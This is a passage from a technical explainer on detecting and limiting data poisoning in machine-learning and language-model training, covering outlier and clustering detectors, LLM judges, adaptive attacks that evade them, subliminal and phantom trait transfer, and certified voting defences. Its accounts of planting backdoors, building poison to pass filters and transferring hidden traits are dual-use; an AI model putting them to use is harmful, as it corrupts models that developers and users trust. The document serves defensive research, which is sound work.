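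TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian text much more bluntly. They used a program to sort it into 200 topics, then removed every topic with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This presumably removed much propaganda, but it must also have removed honest history and journalism, and the model will have learned less about those subjects from Russian sources.

A team can estimate what share of its pipeline's rejections are mistakes by reading a random sample of the rejected documents. If 30 of 300 turn out to be good, about 10% of all rejections are probably mistakes. Sampling each language and topic separately is worth the extra work, because a filter that is right 90% of the time overall may still reject nearly everything written in one dialect.

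## Detecting poisoned examples by their content and effect

Other detectors look for poison that passes rules and drift checks. They score each example by how it compares with its neighbours, how a trained model represents it internally, or how it changes a model's behaviour. A program then removes the examples whose scores cross a threshold. Recall is the share of the poison that a detector removes, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it removes by mistake. A stricter threshold usually raises both.

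Researchers developed most of the basic methods before 2020 for small image and text classifiers. The methods worked well against some attacks of that time, but similar results on language-model data are rare.

### Distance from the class centre

The simplest detector removes examples that lie far from the rest of their class. It takes each example as a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or word counts, and averages the lists for each label to find the centre of that class. It keeps an example x with label y only if

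‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y,

where μ_y is the class centre and r_y is a radius that the defender chooses. A second version measures distance only along the line that joins the centres of two classes.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested these checks against attackers who wanted to raise the classifier's overall error. They set the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each check also discarded 30% of the clean examples. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, none of their attacks raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. A review has many more irrelevant features than a small digit image, so an attacker can do more harm with examples that stay near the centre.

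Those results assume the defender knows the true class centres. A real defender usually has to compute them from data that may contain poison, which lets the attacker pull a centre towards the poisoned examples. With centres computed this way, 30% poison raised the error on the digits to 40%. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that the damage stayed small when poison made up 5% or less. The method therefore needs either a clean reference sample or good reason to think that poison is scarce. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) presents attacks built to pass such checks with at most 3% poison.

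### Labels that disagree with their neighbours

A nearest-neighbour check compares each example with the k examples most similar to it. If a photograph is labelled "penguin" but nine of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "robin", the "penguin" label is probably wrong.

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a program that gives each training example the most common label among its neighbours if that label's share reaches a chosen threshold, which was one half in the main test. The paper reports tests on three two-class problems (breast tumours, handwritten digits and spam) with only 100 training examples each. The attacker flipped the labels that would do the most damage. With 20% of the labels flipped, the classifier's error rose to between 2.8 and 6 times its normal level. Relabelling returned the error to about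 normal on two of the datasets and slightly above normal on the digits.

The defender needs a small trusted dataset to choose k. The check also slightly raised the error when there was no attack, probably because it relabelled some genuine examples near the boundary between classes.

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, applied the same idea to poison with correct labels. In one attack they tested, the attacker wants the model to mistake one photograph of an aeroplane for a frog. The attacker makes small changes to photographs of frogs until a neural network represents them almost the same way as the aeroplane. People still see frogs, so the label "frog" looks right, but a model trained on the altered photographs learns to classify the aeroplane as a frog.

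The defence compares images by their representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes just before it assigns a label. The altered frog images have representations close to those of aeroplanes, so their label isn't the most common one among their k nearest neighbours. As a rule, k should be more than twice the number of poisoned images, so that clean images outnumber poisoned ones among the neighbours.

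| Method | Poisoned images removed, of 800 | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, k = 5,000 | 799 | 0.6% |
| Distance from the class centre | 395 | 1% |
| One-class SVM, another outlier detector | 168 | 1% |
| Random removal | 84 | 10% |

The 800 images came from 16 attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 50 poisoned images. In a second type of attack, with five poisoned images and 500 clean ones, the nearest-neighbour check again removed nearly all the poisoned images, but it also removed 4.3% of the clean ones.

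Peri and colleagues first trained the network that computes the representations on clean data only. A team can do the same if it has tens of thousands of verified images, but not if it collects everything from strangers. The check would probably also miss the yellow sticker from the bird example. A network trained on clean photographs should give a penguin with a sticker a similar representation to other penguins, so its neighbours would have the same label.

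### Training with and without an example

Reject on negative impact (RONI) directly measures how much a suspect example harms a model. It trains one model with the example and one without, tests both on trusted data, and rejects the example if including it causes too many extra mistakes.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its users' email, with messages containing a whole dictionary. Once the filter had learned that these messages were spam, it treated ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

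For each incoming message, the defence trained small filters on 20 earlier messages, with and without the new one, and counted their mistakes on another 50. It repeated this with five random samples and averaged the results. Each dictionary attack message made the filters misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while each ordinary spam message caused at most 4.4 more such mistakes. A threshold between those numbers caught all the attack messages and flagged none of the 120 ordinary ones.

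RONI failed completely against a targeted version of the attack, in which the attacker tries to block one future message, such as a competitor's bid, by sending spam containing the words likely to appear in it. The harm doesn't show on the 50 test messages because none of them resembles the targeted message. RONI also misses backdoors, because the trusted data won't contain the trigger.

The method also needs a trusted pool of data and several training runs per example. Those runs take little compute for a filter that learns from 20 messages, but far too much for a large language model. Testing each contributor's whole batch at once takes far fewer runs, but rejecting a batch also discards its good examples.

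### Clusters inside a trained model

A model with a backdoor can give two images the same label for different reasons. It labels an ordinary penguin "penguin" because of its shape, and a robin with a sticker "penguin" because of the sticker. Activation clustering looks for this difference inside the model. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, describe the following steps:

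1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and save the activations (the outputs of the artificial neurons) in the last hidden layer.
3. Group the activations by label and compress each list to about ten numbers.
4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each point with the nearest of two centres.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

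The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for clean data. In the tests, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while in a poisoned class the smaller cluster usually contained nearly all the poisoned examples and almost nothing else. Cluster size is therefore a quick test if the defender can assume the attacker poisoned only a small part of the class.

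A slower test worked better. The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to label that cluster. If the model classifies most of the images labelled "penguin" as "robin", they are probably mislabelled robins.

On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the method put 99.97% of the examples in the right cluster, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews with 10%. It needs no clean data, but the defender has to train at least one model on the suspect data. These poison rates are also very high. Chen and colleagues couldn't test the method on traffic signs with 10% poison or less because they couldn't plant a backdoor in the model at those rates.

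The slower test also depends on the poisoned examples having wrong labels. If the attacker puts stickers on real penguins, the new model will classify them as penguins and the cluster will look legitimate.

Later studies found other weaknesses. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clean and poisoned examples don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), a score for how cleanly the two clusters separate could not distinguish clean sets of images from sets that included backdoor examples, and many clean sets even looked more suspicious. This test was harder than the original because the models' weaknesses came from normal training, not from planted examples.

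### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced a method that uses the same kind of internal representation but finds the direction in which the examples of a class vary most. If a group of poisoned examples lies far from the rest, that direction tends to point towards it.

The program trains a model on the suspect data and computes the representation R(x) of every example. For each label, it subtracts the mean representation R̄, then finds the top singular direction v, which is the direction of greatest variation. The score of example i is

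τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².

The program removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

Suppose five photographs have the label "penguin" and the network represents each with two numbers. Photograph E is a robin with a sticker. The mean is (10, 10) and v is (0.6, 0.8).

| Photograph | Representation | After subtracting the mean | Projection on v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
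| A | (4, 2) | (−6, −8) | −10 | 100 |
| B | (3, 9) | (−7, −1) | −5 | 25 |
| C | (11, 3) | (1, −7) | −5 | 25 |
| D | (10, 10) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| E | (22, 26) | (12, 16) | 20 | 400 |

For E, the projection is 12 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.8 = 20, and its square is 400, four times the next highest score. Distance from the mean would also have exposed E in this small example. But real representations have many more dimensions, and Tran and colleagues found that the lengths of clean and poisoned representations overlapped substantially, while their projections on v separated clearly.

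They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding to one class 250 or 500 mislabelled images that carried a small mark. After one round of removal, between 0 and 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, and at most 7 of the 500. In the case where 57 remained, the mark triggered the attacker's chosen label only 2% of the time in the retrained model, down from 74% before the removal.

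The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, because the program removes one and a half times that limit from every class. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, including at least 3,500 of the 50,000 clean images, or 7%.

The method also has trouble with rare poison. Tran and colleagues proved that it separates the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

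where ε is the poisoned share of the class, the two μ terms are the groups' mean representations, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. When ε is 5%, the means have to be about 11σ apart. For 250 documents among 100 million in a single group, they would have to be about 1,550σ apart. The method can work without meeting this condition, but the proof offers little comfort for a web-scale corpus.

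In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had no visible trigger and no wrong labels. Spectral signatures were tested on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the defender knew which class to inspect. The method found none of the poisoned images in most pairs of classes, and about half in the best case, because their representations were too close to those of the clean images.

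Researchers are still working on spectral signature detection for models that process code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on such models succeeded every time with only 1% of the training data poisoned, a fifth of the lowest rate in the method's original tests.

### Perplexity and quality filters for text

Most pretraining text has no class labels, so a detector can't group examples by class and look for outliers in each group. Developers more often score each document separately. A perplexity filter removes documents that a language model predicts badly. This should catch gibberish and rare trigger words, but poisoned text can be easier to predict than ordinary text.

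*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) evaluates a perplexity filter on poisoned training data for three benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities. With a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the filter found 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other two. In all three datasets, the poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones. In a set of tweets, for example, the median was 59 for poisoned inputs and 233 for clean ones.

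Removing the most predictable text instead would have caught more of this poison. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to remove the most or the least predictable text, and removing both discards more good data.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested filters on the output of Poison Fountain, the project that serves faulty material to AI crawlers. They collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and checked a sample by hand. About two thirds of the sample contained at least one false claim, misused or invented programming function, or piece of broken logic.

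The filters mostly failed to detect these defects. A public pipeline for cleaning code kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Filtering reduced the share of defective files only from 66.5% to 65.2%. Results varied more for text other than code. One pipeline kept 50.8% of the poisoned text and 55.3% of genuine technical documentation, which has a similar format. A second kept 13.0% of the poisoned text and 0.3% of the documentation, and a third kept 0.1% and 0.2%. The pipelines were therefore rejecting text because of its format rather than its errors.

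Learned quality classifiers did no better. One rated 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. The text reads like documentation, which such classifiers tend to score highly. Zhang and colleagues also ran data from three published poisoning attacks through the filters, and the poisoned versions passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean originals.

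The researchers did not train models on the Poison Fountain material, so its effect is unknown. The amount in circulation seems small, since they found 14 captures of its feed in Common Crawl's crawls from January to June 2026.

Detectors made for a particular kind of data get better results. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for training data that combines images and text. The filter compares how different features rank the same examples. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison, and at least 90% in every dataset, with a false-positive rate of 5.4%. Three other filters averaged 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% recall on the same datasets. It would be useful for other teams to try to reproduce this on attacks that the filter's developers did not choose.

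Another approach is to train a temporary model to find the trigger. *SCOUT* (2025) describes a defence for text classifiers that trains this model on a balanced part of the data and measures how strongly each word pushes it towards a given label. Words with unusually strong effects become suspected triggers. The defence removes the suspicious examples that contain them, then trains the final model. This added 19–32% to the time of a single fine-tuning run.

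For pretraining, a probe would probably have to be trained on most of the corpus, because a random tenth would contain only about 25 of 250 poisoned documents, too few for the probe to learn the backdoor and reveal the trigger.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read every document and judge whether it looks harmful, false or manipulative. This method needs no labels and no model trained on the suspect data, and the defender can describe new kinds of poison in plain words.

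Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same written criteria that their human reviewers had used for the Poison Fountain sample. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92. Careful reading isn't enough to check whether a programming function exists or a sports team is real, so a reviewer that can run code and look up facts might do better, though it would cost more to run.

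Filtering fine-tuning data has had mixed results. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a model acting as judge caught some standard attacks, but it flagged the poison from a newer attack about as rarely as it flagged clean data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, a language-model judge and other filters missed most of the poison, which consisted of ordinary, relevant questions and answers with nothing harmful in them.

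Even flawless inspection of an example doesn't always reveal how it will affect a model when combined with others. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples, which failed to plant a backdoor. When they mixed the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format, the backdoor became reliable.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model may connect the behaviour with the task and ignore the trigger. Clean examples of the same task let the model learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger. A team that tests a contributor's batch by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone could therefore judge it harmless, then create the backdoor by adding its own clean data. The test should use the same mixture of data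 that the final model will learn from.

The computation needed for review depends mainly on the size of the reviewing model. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it without training. A reviewing model as large as the one being trained would therefore add about a third to the training computation, and one a tenth of that size would add about 3%. Generating long explanations of each verdict would add more.

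### Tracing bad behaviour back to examples

Attribution methods start from a bad output and look for the training examples that caused it. A common version uses gradients. The gradient for a piece of text is the list of small parameter changes that would make the model more likely to produce it. The program computes the gradient g_bad for the bad output and g_z for each training example z, then scores the example by

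s(z) = g_bad · g_z.

A large positive score means that both gradients move the parameters in similar directions, so training on z probably made the bad output more likely. The program ranks all the examples by score, and an engineer inspects the highest-scoring ones.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a test on 5,000 instruction-following examples, 5% of them poisoned. Each poisoned example began with the letters "TY", and its answer had the opposite sentiment. Gradient methods did poorly because the poisoned examples were otherwise very similar to the clean ones. A new method that traces gradients through the model's internal representations ranked almost all the poisoned examples above the clean ones.

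This is an excellent result for an investigation, but the method needs a prompt that already produces the bad behaviour, so it can't find a backdoor whose trigger nobody has noticed. Computing a gradient for every example also takes roughly as much work as a training pass over the dataset, which is manageable for 5,000 examples but requires a lot of computation for a pretraining corpus.

A simple text search was enough to find the poisoned examples in the customer-service case described earlier. Attribution would be more useful if the examples had no wording in common.

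### When nearly everything flagged is clean

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The filter removes 225 poisoned documents and leaves 25. It also removes about 100,000 clean ones, so only about one in 445 of the removed documents is poisoned.

People would need almost 1,700 hours to read all the flagged documents at a minute each. Removing them automatically makes sense here, even though more than 99% of them are clean. Those 100,000 clean documents are only a thousandth of the corpus, and losing them should barely affect the model unless they are concentrated in a rare language or subject.

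The same filter is much more practical in fine-tuning. If 250 of 200,000 examples are poisoned, it flags 225 poisoned examples and about 200 clean ones. One person could read them all in about seven hours and restore the clean ones.

A filter that misses 25 poisoned documents may still be good enough, because it only has to leave fewer than the attack needs. The gibberish backdoor that Anthropic describes needed more than 100 documents, so a filter with 60% recall, which would cut the original 250 to 100, would probably defeat it. Some fine-tuning attacks need fewer, and nobody knows the number for most other behaviours.

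The results are worse with measured rates than with this invented filter's. At TraceGuard's average rates, filtering would leave about 4 of the 250 poisoned documents in the corpus but remove 5.4 million clean ones. With the best result from the perplexity tests on benchmark data, it would leave 243 poisoned documents and might remove as many as 5 million clean ones. Neither set of rates comes from web text, so a real pretraining filter could do better or worse.

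The attacker can also respond by planting more poisoned documents. If the filter catches a fraction r of them (its recall), 250/(1 − r) must reach the filter for 250 to get through. The table shows how many pages the attacker would have to try to comment on, using the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments and assuming that each surviving comment counts as one poisoned document.

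| Recall of the added filter | Poisoned documents that must reach it | Pages to attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 625 | 480,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 1.9 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | 19 million |

Automated posting could perhaps produce the number of comments in the third row, but that many would be more likely to set off spam filters, source quotas and searches for repeated text. So even an imperfect detector makes the attack harder. Anthropic also thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. But this advantage shrinks if the attacker can test the poison against the same filter in advance and rewrite it until it passes, which may take much less effort than posting ten times as many comments.

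## Attackers who adapt to the checks, and guarantees that need no detection

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on poison that was not designed to evade them. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs poison to pass it. The attacker needs no inside access if developers publish their filters. Some defences instead limit the damage that a given amount of poison can do, whether or not anyone finds it.

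### Poison built to pass outlier tests

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, assumed a powerful attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, and who could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean ones. The defender removed the most anomalous 5% of each class and trained a linear classifier on the rest.

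The researchers tried five outlier tests, one at a time, and an attack had to succeed against all of them. The tests removed examples that were far from their class centre, far from it along the line between the two class centres, far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, poorly fitted by an initial model, or outside the dataset's main patterns of variation.

| Dataset | Training examples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
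|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or legitimate | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |

For the emails, 3% is about 124 messages.

The attacks work partly because the poisoned examples sit close together. A nearest-neighbour test flags a single message far from all the others, but if the attacker puts ten in almost the same place, each has plenty of close neighbours. Grouping also weakens tests that learn from the suspect data. Fitting ten similar examples lowers a model's training loss more than fitting one, and the main patterns of variation in the data shift to include them.

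Grouping doesn't get poison past the class-centre tests, because 3% poison barely moves a centre. To pass those tests, the attacker calculates which position within the permitted distance does the most damage. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the kind of two-class linear model they attacked, two distinct examples repeated many times can do as much harm as a varied set of the same size. Removing exact duplicates is a weak defence, since the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

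One of the attacks took 27 seconds to calculate poison that raised the error on the emails to 17%, while another took 286 minutes.

The tests still stopped every older attack the researchers tried, and without a limit on distance from the class centre an attacker could do far more harm. But dropping the nearest-neighbour and main-pattern tests would not have helped the attacker at all. A team that runs five detectors therefore can't assume that each one adds protection until someone has tried to get past all of them at once.

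The experiment also favours the attacker because the poisoned emails and reviews were lists of word counts, which need not correspond to any readable sentence. A person or a language filter might have caught some of them.

### Hiding from detectors that look inside the model

Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on poisoned and clean examples forming separate groups inside a trained model. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) describes an attack that pushes the groups together. With ordinary poison in CIFAR-10, clustering scored 0.979 at separating the two groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After filtering and retraining, the backdoor worked 1.7% of the time. With the adaptive attack, the score fell to 0.182 and the backdoor still worked 76.4% of the time.

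That attack seems to require control of the training process as well as the data, so it matters most when an outside contractor trains the model. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) presents an attack that requires control of only the data. The attacker adds extra poisoned examples that discourage the model from representing the triggered images as a separate group. The backdoor kept a high success rate, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly fell.

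These detectors remain useful against attackers who copy a published attack unchanged, but a clean result is weak evidence that the data is free of poisoning by an attacker who has read about the detector.

### When nothing in the example is wrong

Clean-label poison can get past even a perfect check of individual examples. An honest zoo visitor could have taken the same photograph of a penguin behind a yellow sticker, so any such check that accepts the visitor's photograph also accepts the attacker's.

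The picture is harmful only as part of a pattern in which many penguins, and no other birds, appear with stickers. A check of the whole dataset could find that pattern, but it would also find every other detail that usually goes with one label, such as snow behind penguins. Someone would then have to decide which details an attacker had planted.

"Subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is harder still to detect by inspection. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter keeps only the answers that consist entirely of numbers and separators. A "student" model that has never seen the instruction trains on the remaining lists (10,000 in Nief and colleagues' version). When asked for its favourite animal,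 the student sometimes names cats much more often than before training.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite a theorem from the original work that helps explain this. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student started with the same weights, and the teacher's weights have since moved by a small amount Δ. On an input x, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

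Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖².

This can't be negative, whatever x is about. Training on the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, including the part of the change that produced the love of cats. The argument fails if the student started with different weights from the teacher. It also doesn't establish how far the student must move before its behaviour visibly changes.

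The shared starting point seems to matter in practice. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports an attempt to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers from an OLMo model to a Qwen model through number lists. After training, the Qwen model named each animal no more often than before.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the size of the add-on matrices used in LoRA fine-tuning. The effect was weak when the matrices were very small or very large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one setting, a Qwen student trained with its default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with no prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

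They call the effect a fragile artefact, which fits their tests on open models. In the original work, the effect also appeared in OpenAI models whose fine-tuning method is not public, so LoRA may not always be necessary.

According to *Beyond Owls* (2026), a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent environment can also transfer this way, though the result is sensitive to the exact set-up. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports transfer through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, with strong effects for two of five traits in GPT-4.1 nano. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) passed a trait to a student model through the scores that a judging model gave its answers. A team that uses a model to grade answers should therefore record which model it used, even if that model writes none of the training text.

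The effect does not appear to grow when models repeatedly train on one another's output. Across seven traits in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), it usually faded or held steady over successive generations. In the rare runs where it strengthened, the model's writing got worse.

For number lists, a practical precaution is to avoid fine-tuning a model on data from an untrusted model related to it. Attestations that name the model that generated each synthetic dataset make this possible.

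### Phantom transfer

That precaution doesn't stop *Phantom Transfer*, an attack in which Draganov, Dur and colleagues adapted subliminal learning to ordinary questions and answers. They told a teacher model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to give brief answers to questions from a public instruction dataset. They then removed every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the target or in which a language-model judge detected admiration for it. The remaining answers seemed harmless and appeared only to teach a model to be concise.

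Student models trained on this data still came to favour the target, even when teacher and student belonged to different model families. After training on answers from Gemma 3, a Qwen model chose Reagan as its favourite in 96% of tests and a Llama model in 74%. A newer Gemma model did so in only 6%, so the strength of the effect is hard to predict. Models trained on clean versions of the data chose him in 0% of tests in this comparison.

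The researchers tested 11 defences that act on the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after some of them.

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
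| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on real samples of this poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The fully informed judge had caught other attacks but flagged at most 5.8% of this poison. Paraphrasing cut the Reagan result by more than two thirds but failed completely for the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing.

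A large practical weakness of the attack is that its success depends on the poison's share of the data. Every training example was poisoned in the main tests. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000. For the gibberish backdoor, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. A team can therefore reduce the risk from this attack by mixing data from independent suppliers and limiting how much each one provides. The dangerous case is buying a whole fine-tuning set from one supplier or generating it with one borrowed model.

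Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoored version, in which hints of Reagan in the question triggered a preference for Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 examples were clean. It too survived both paraphrasing and the informed judge.

### Bounding the damage by voting

If a team can't rely on finding poison, it can train in a way that limits what each poisoned example can change. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this with many small models:

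1. Hash each training example and use the result to assign it to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give a new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes.

The part an example is assigned to depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing an example changes only one part. The other k − 1 models train on the same data as before. Their training must also be exactly repeatable, which Levine and Feizi ensure by sorting the examples and fixing the random seeds. One added or removed example can therefore change at most one vote.

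In the worst case, every changed vote moves from the winner to the runner-up. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then after ρ such changes they have n₁ − ρ and n₂ + ρ. The winner stays ahead or level as long as

ρ ≤ (n₁ − n₂)/2.

Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, and 38 vote "robin" and 12 "penguin". The gap is 26, so 13 changed votes produce a tie at 25 each. The answer is safe against any 13 additions or removals if ties go to "robin", and against any 12 if they go to "penguin".

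Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may have a different hash that moves it to another part, changing both parts. A bound of 13 therefore covers six altered examples.

The proof assumes that a single poisoned example can make its model vote however the attacker likes, so it already covers attackers who adapt. The defender needs no clean data. If at most 13 examples were added to the dataset, training on the clean version would have given the same answer, although that answer might be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

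### What the guarantee costs

The table gives Levine and Feizi's main results. The bound is the number of examples that can be added or removed with half of the test images still correctly classified and covered by the proof. The training times are for one GPU training the models one at a time, although they can also be trained in parallel.

| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy | Bound | Training time |
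|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |

The method works well on digits because a model can learn a useful amount from 50 images. It loses a lot of accuracy on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks trained on the whole dataset exceed 90%. The bound of nine is also far below the 250 or 500 poisoned images in the tests of spectral signatures. Using more models doesn't help on CIFAR-10, because with 250 models each one is right only 35% of the time, so the votes are more spread out and the gaps between vote counts shrink.

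The results are much better if only the labels are in doubt. Levine and Feizi's second method learns general visual features from all the images without using their labels, then divides the labels among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models reached 89% accuracy with a bound of 392 changed labels. This suits a team that trusts its images but buys its labels from outside.

Researchers have since improved the bounds. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduces a version that uses each example to train several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the models to measure worst-case robustness to changed labels. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies ordinary training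 without dividing the data. Exact searches like this usually slow down as models grow.

Better voting schemes may not improve robustness much further. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, dividing the data among models that vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided each model is trained in the most data-efficient way. Larger bounds would then have to come mainly from models that learn more from fewer examples.

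### Why language models are harder to certify

An answer is guaranteed against 250 added documents only if it leads by at least 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models. The largest model in the 250-document experiment trained on about 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models would give each about 520 million, whereas even the smallest model in the experiment trained on about 12 billion. Training all 500 would take about as much computation as training the one large model, but they would perform poorly, and every answer would require running all of them.

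Voting on text is also harder than voting on labels. Two models may split the vote by giving the same advice in different words. If the models vote one token at a time, a changed token affects everything after it, so a sentence's guarantee is only as strong as the guarantee for its weakest token.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) handles this by proving separately that no token will change and that a particular harmful output will not appear. The second guarantee is often what a user cares about.

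Their strongest result is for an agent choosing among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each, which took less than two hours on one GPU. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different valid tool. The voting models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

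Answering took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3. Enough GPUs in parallel could remove the delay, but not the extra computation. Training only the last three layers made answering about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median bound to 163.

The guarantees were weaker for free text. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences into 20 parts and used models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With standard voting, the proof covered about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned comparison, and less than one token on average against nine. A proof that ruled out a specific harmful answer covered more, about 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned comparison and eight or nine tokens against nine.

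Voting also helped where the proof didn't apply. When an attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data, enough to reach every part, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against single models and less than 6% against the 20-model vote. However, the attack was not designed to beat voting, so this result, like a detector's success against ordinary poison, may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

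These bounds cover only the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model already has a backdoor, all 500 copies inherit it. They may then all give the attacker's answer, and the method will certify that answer as very secure.

### When a whole source is bad

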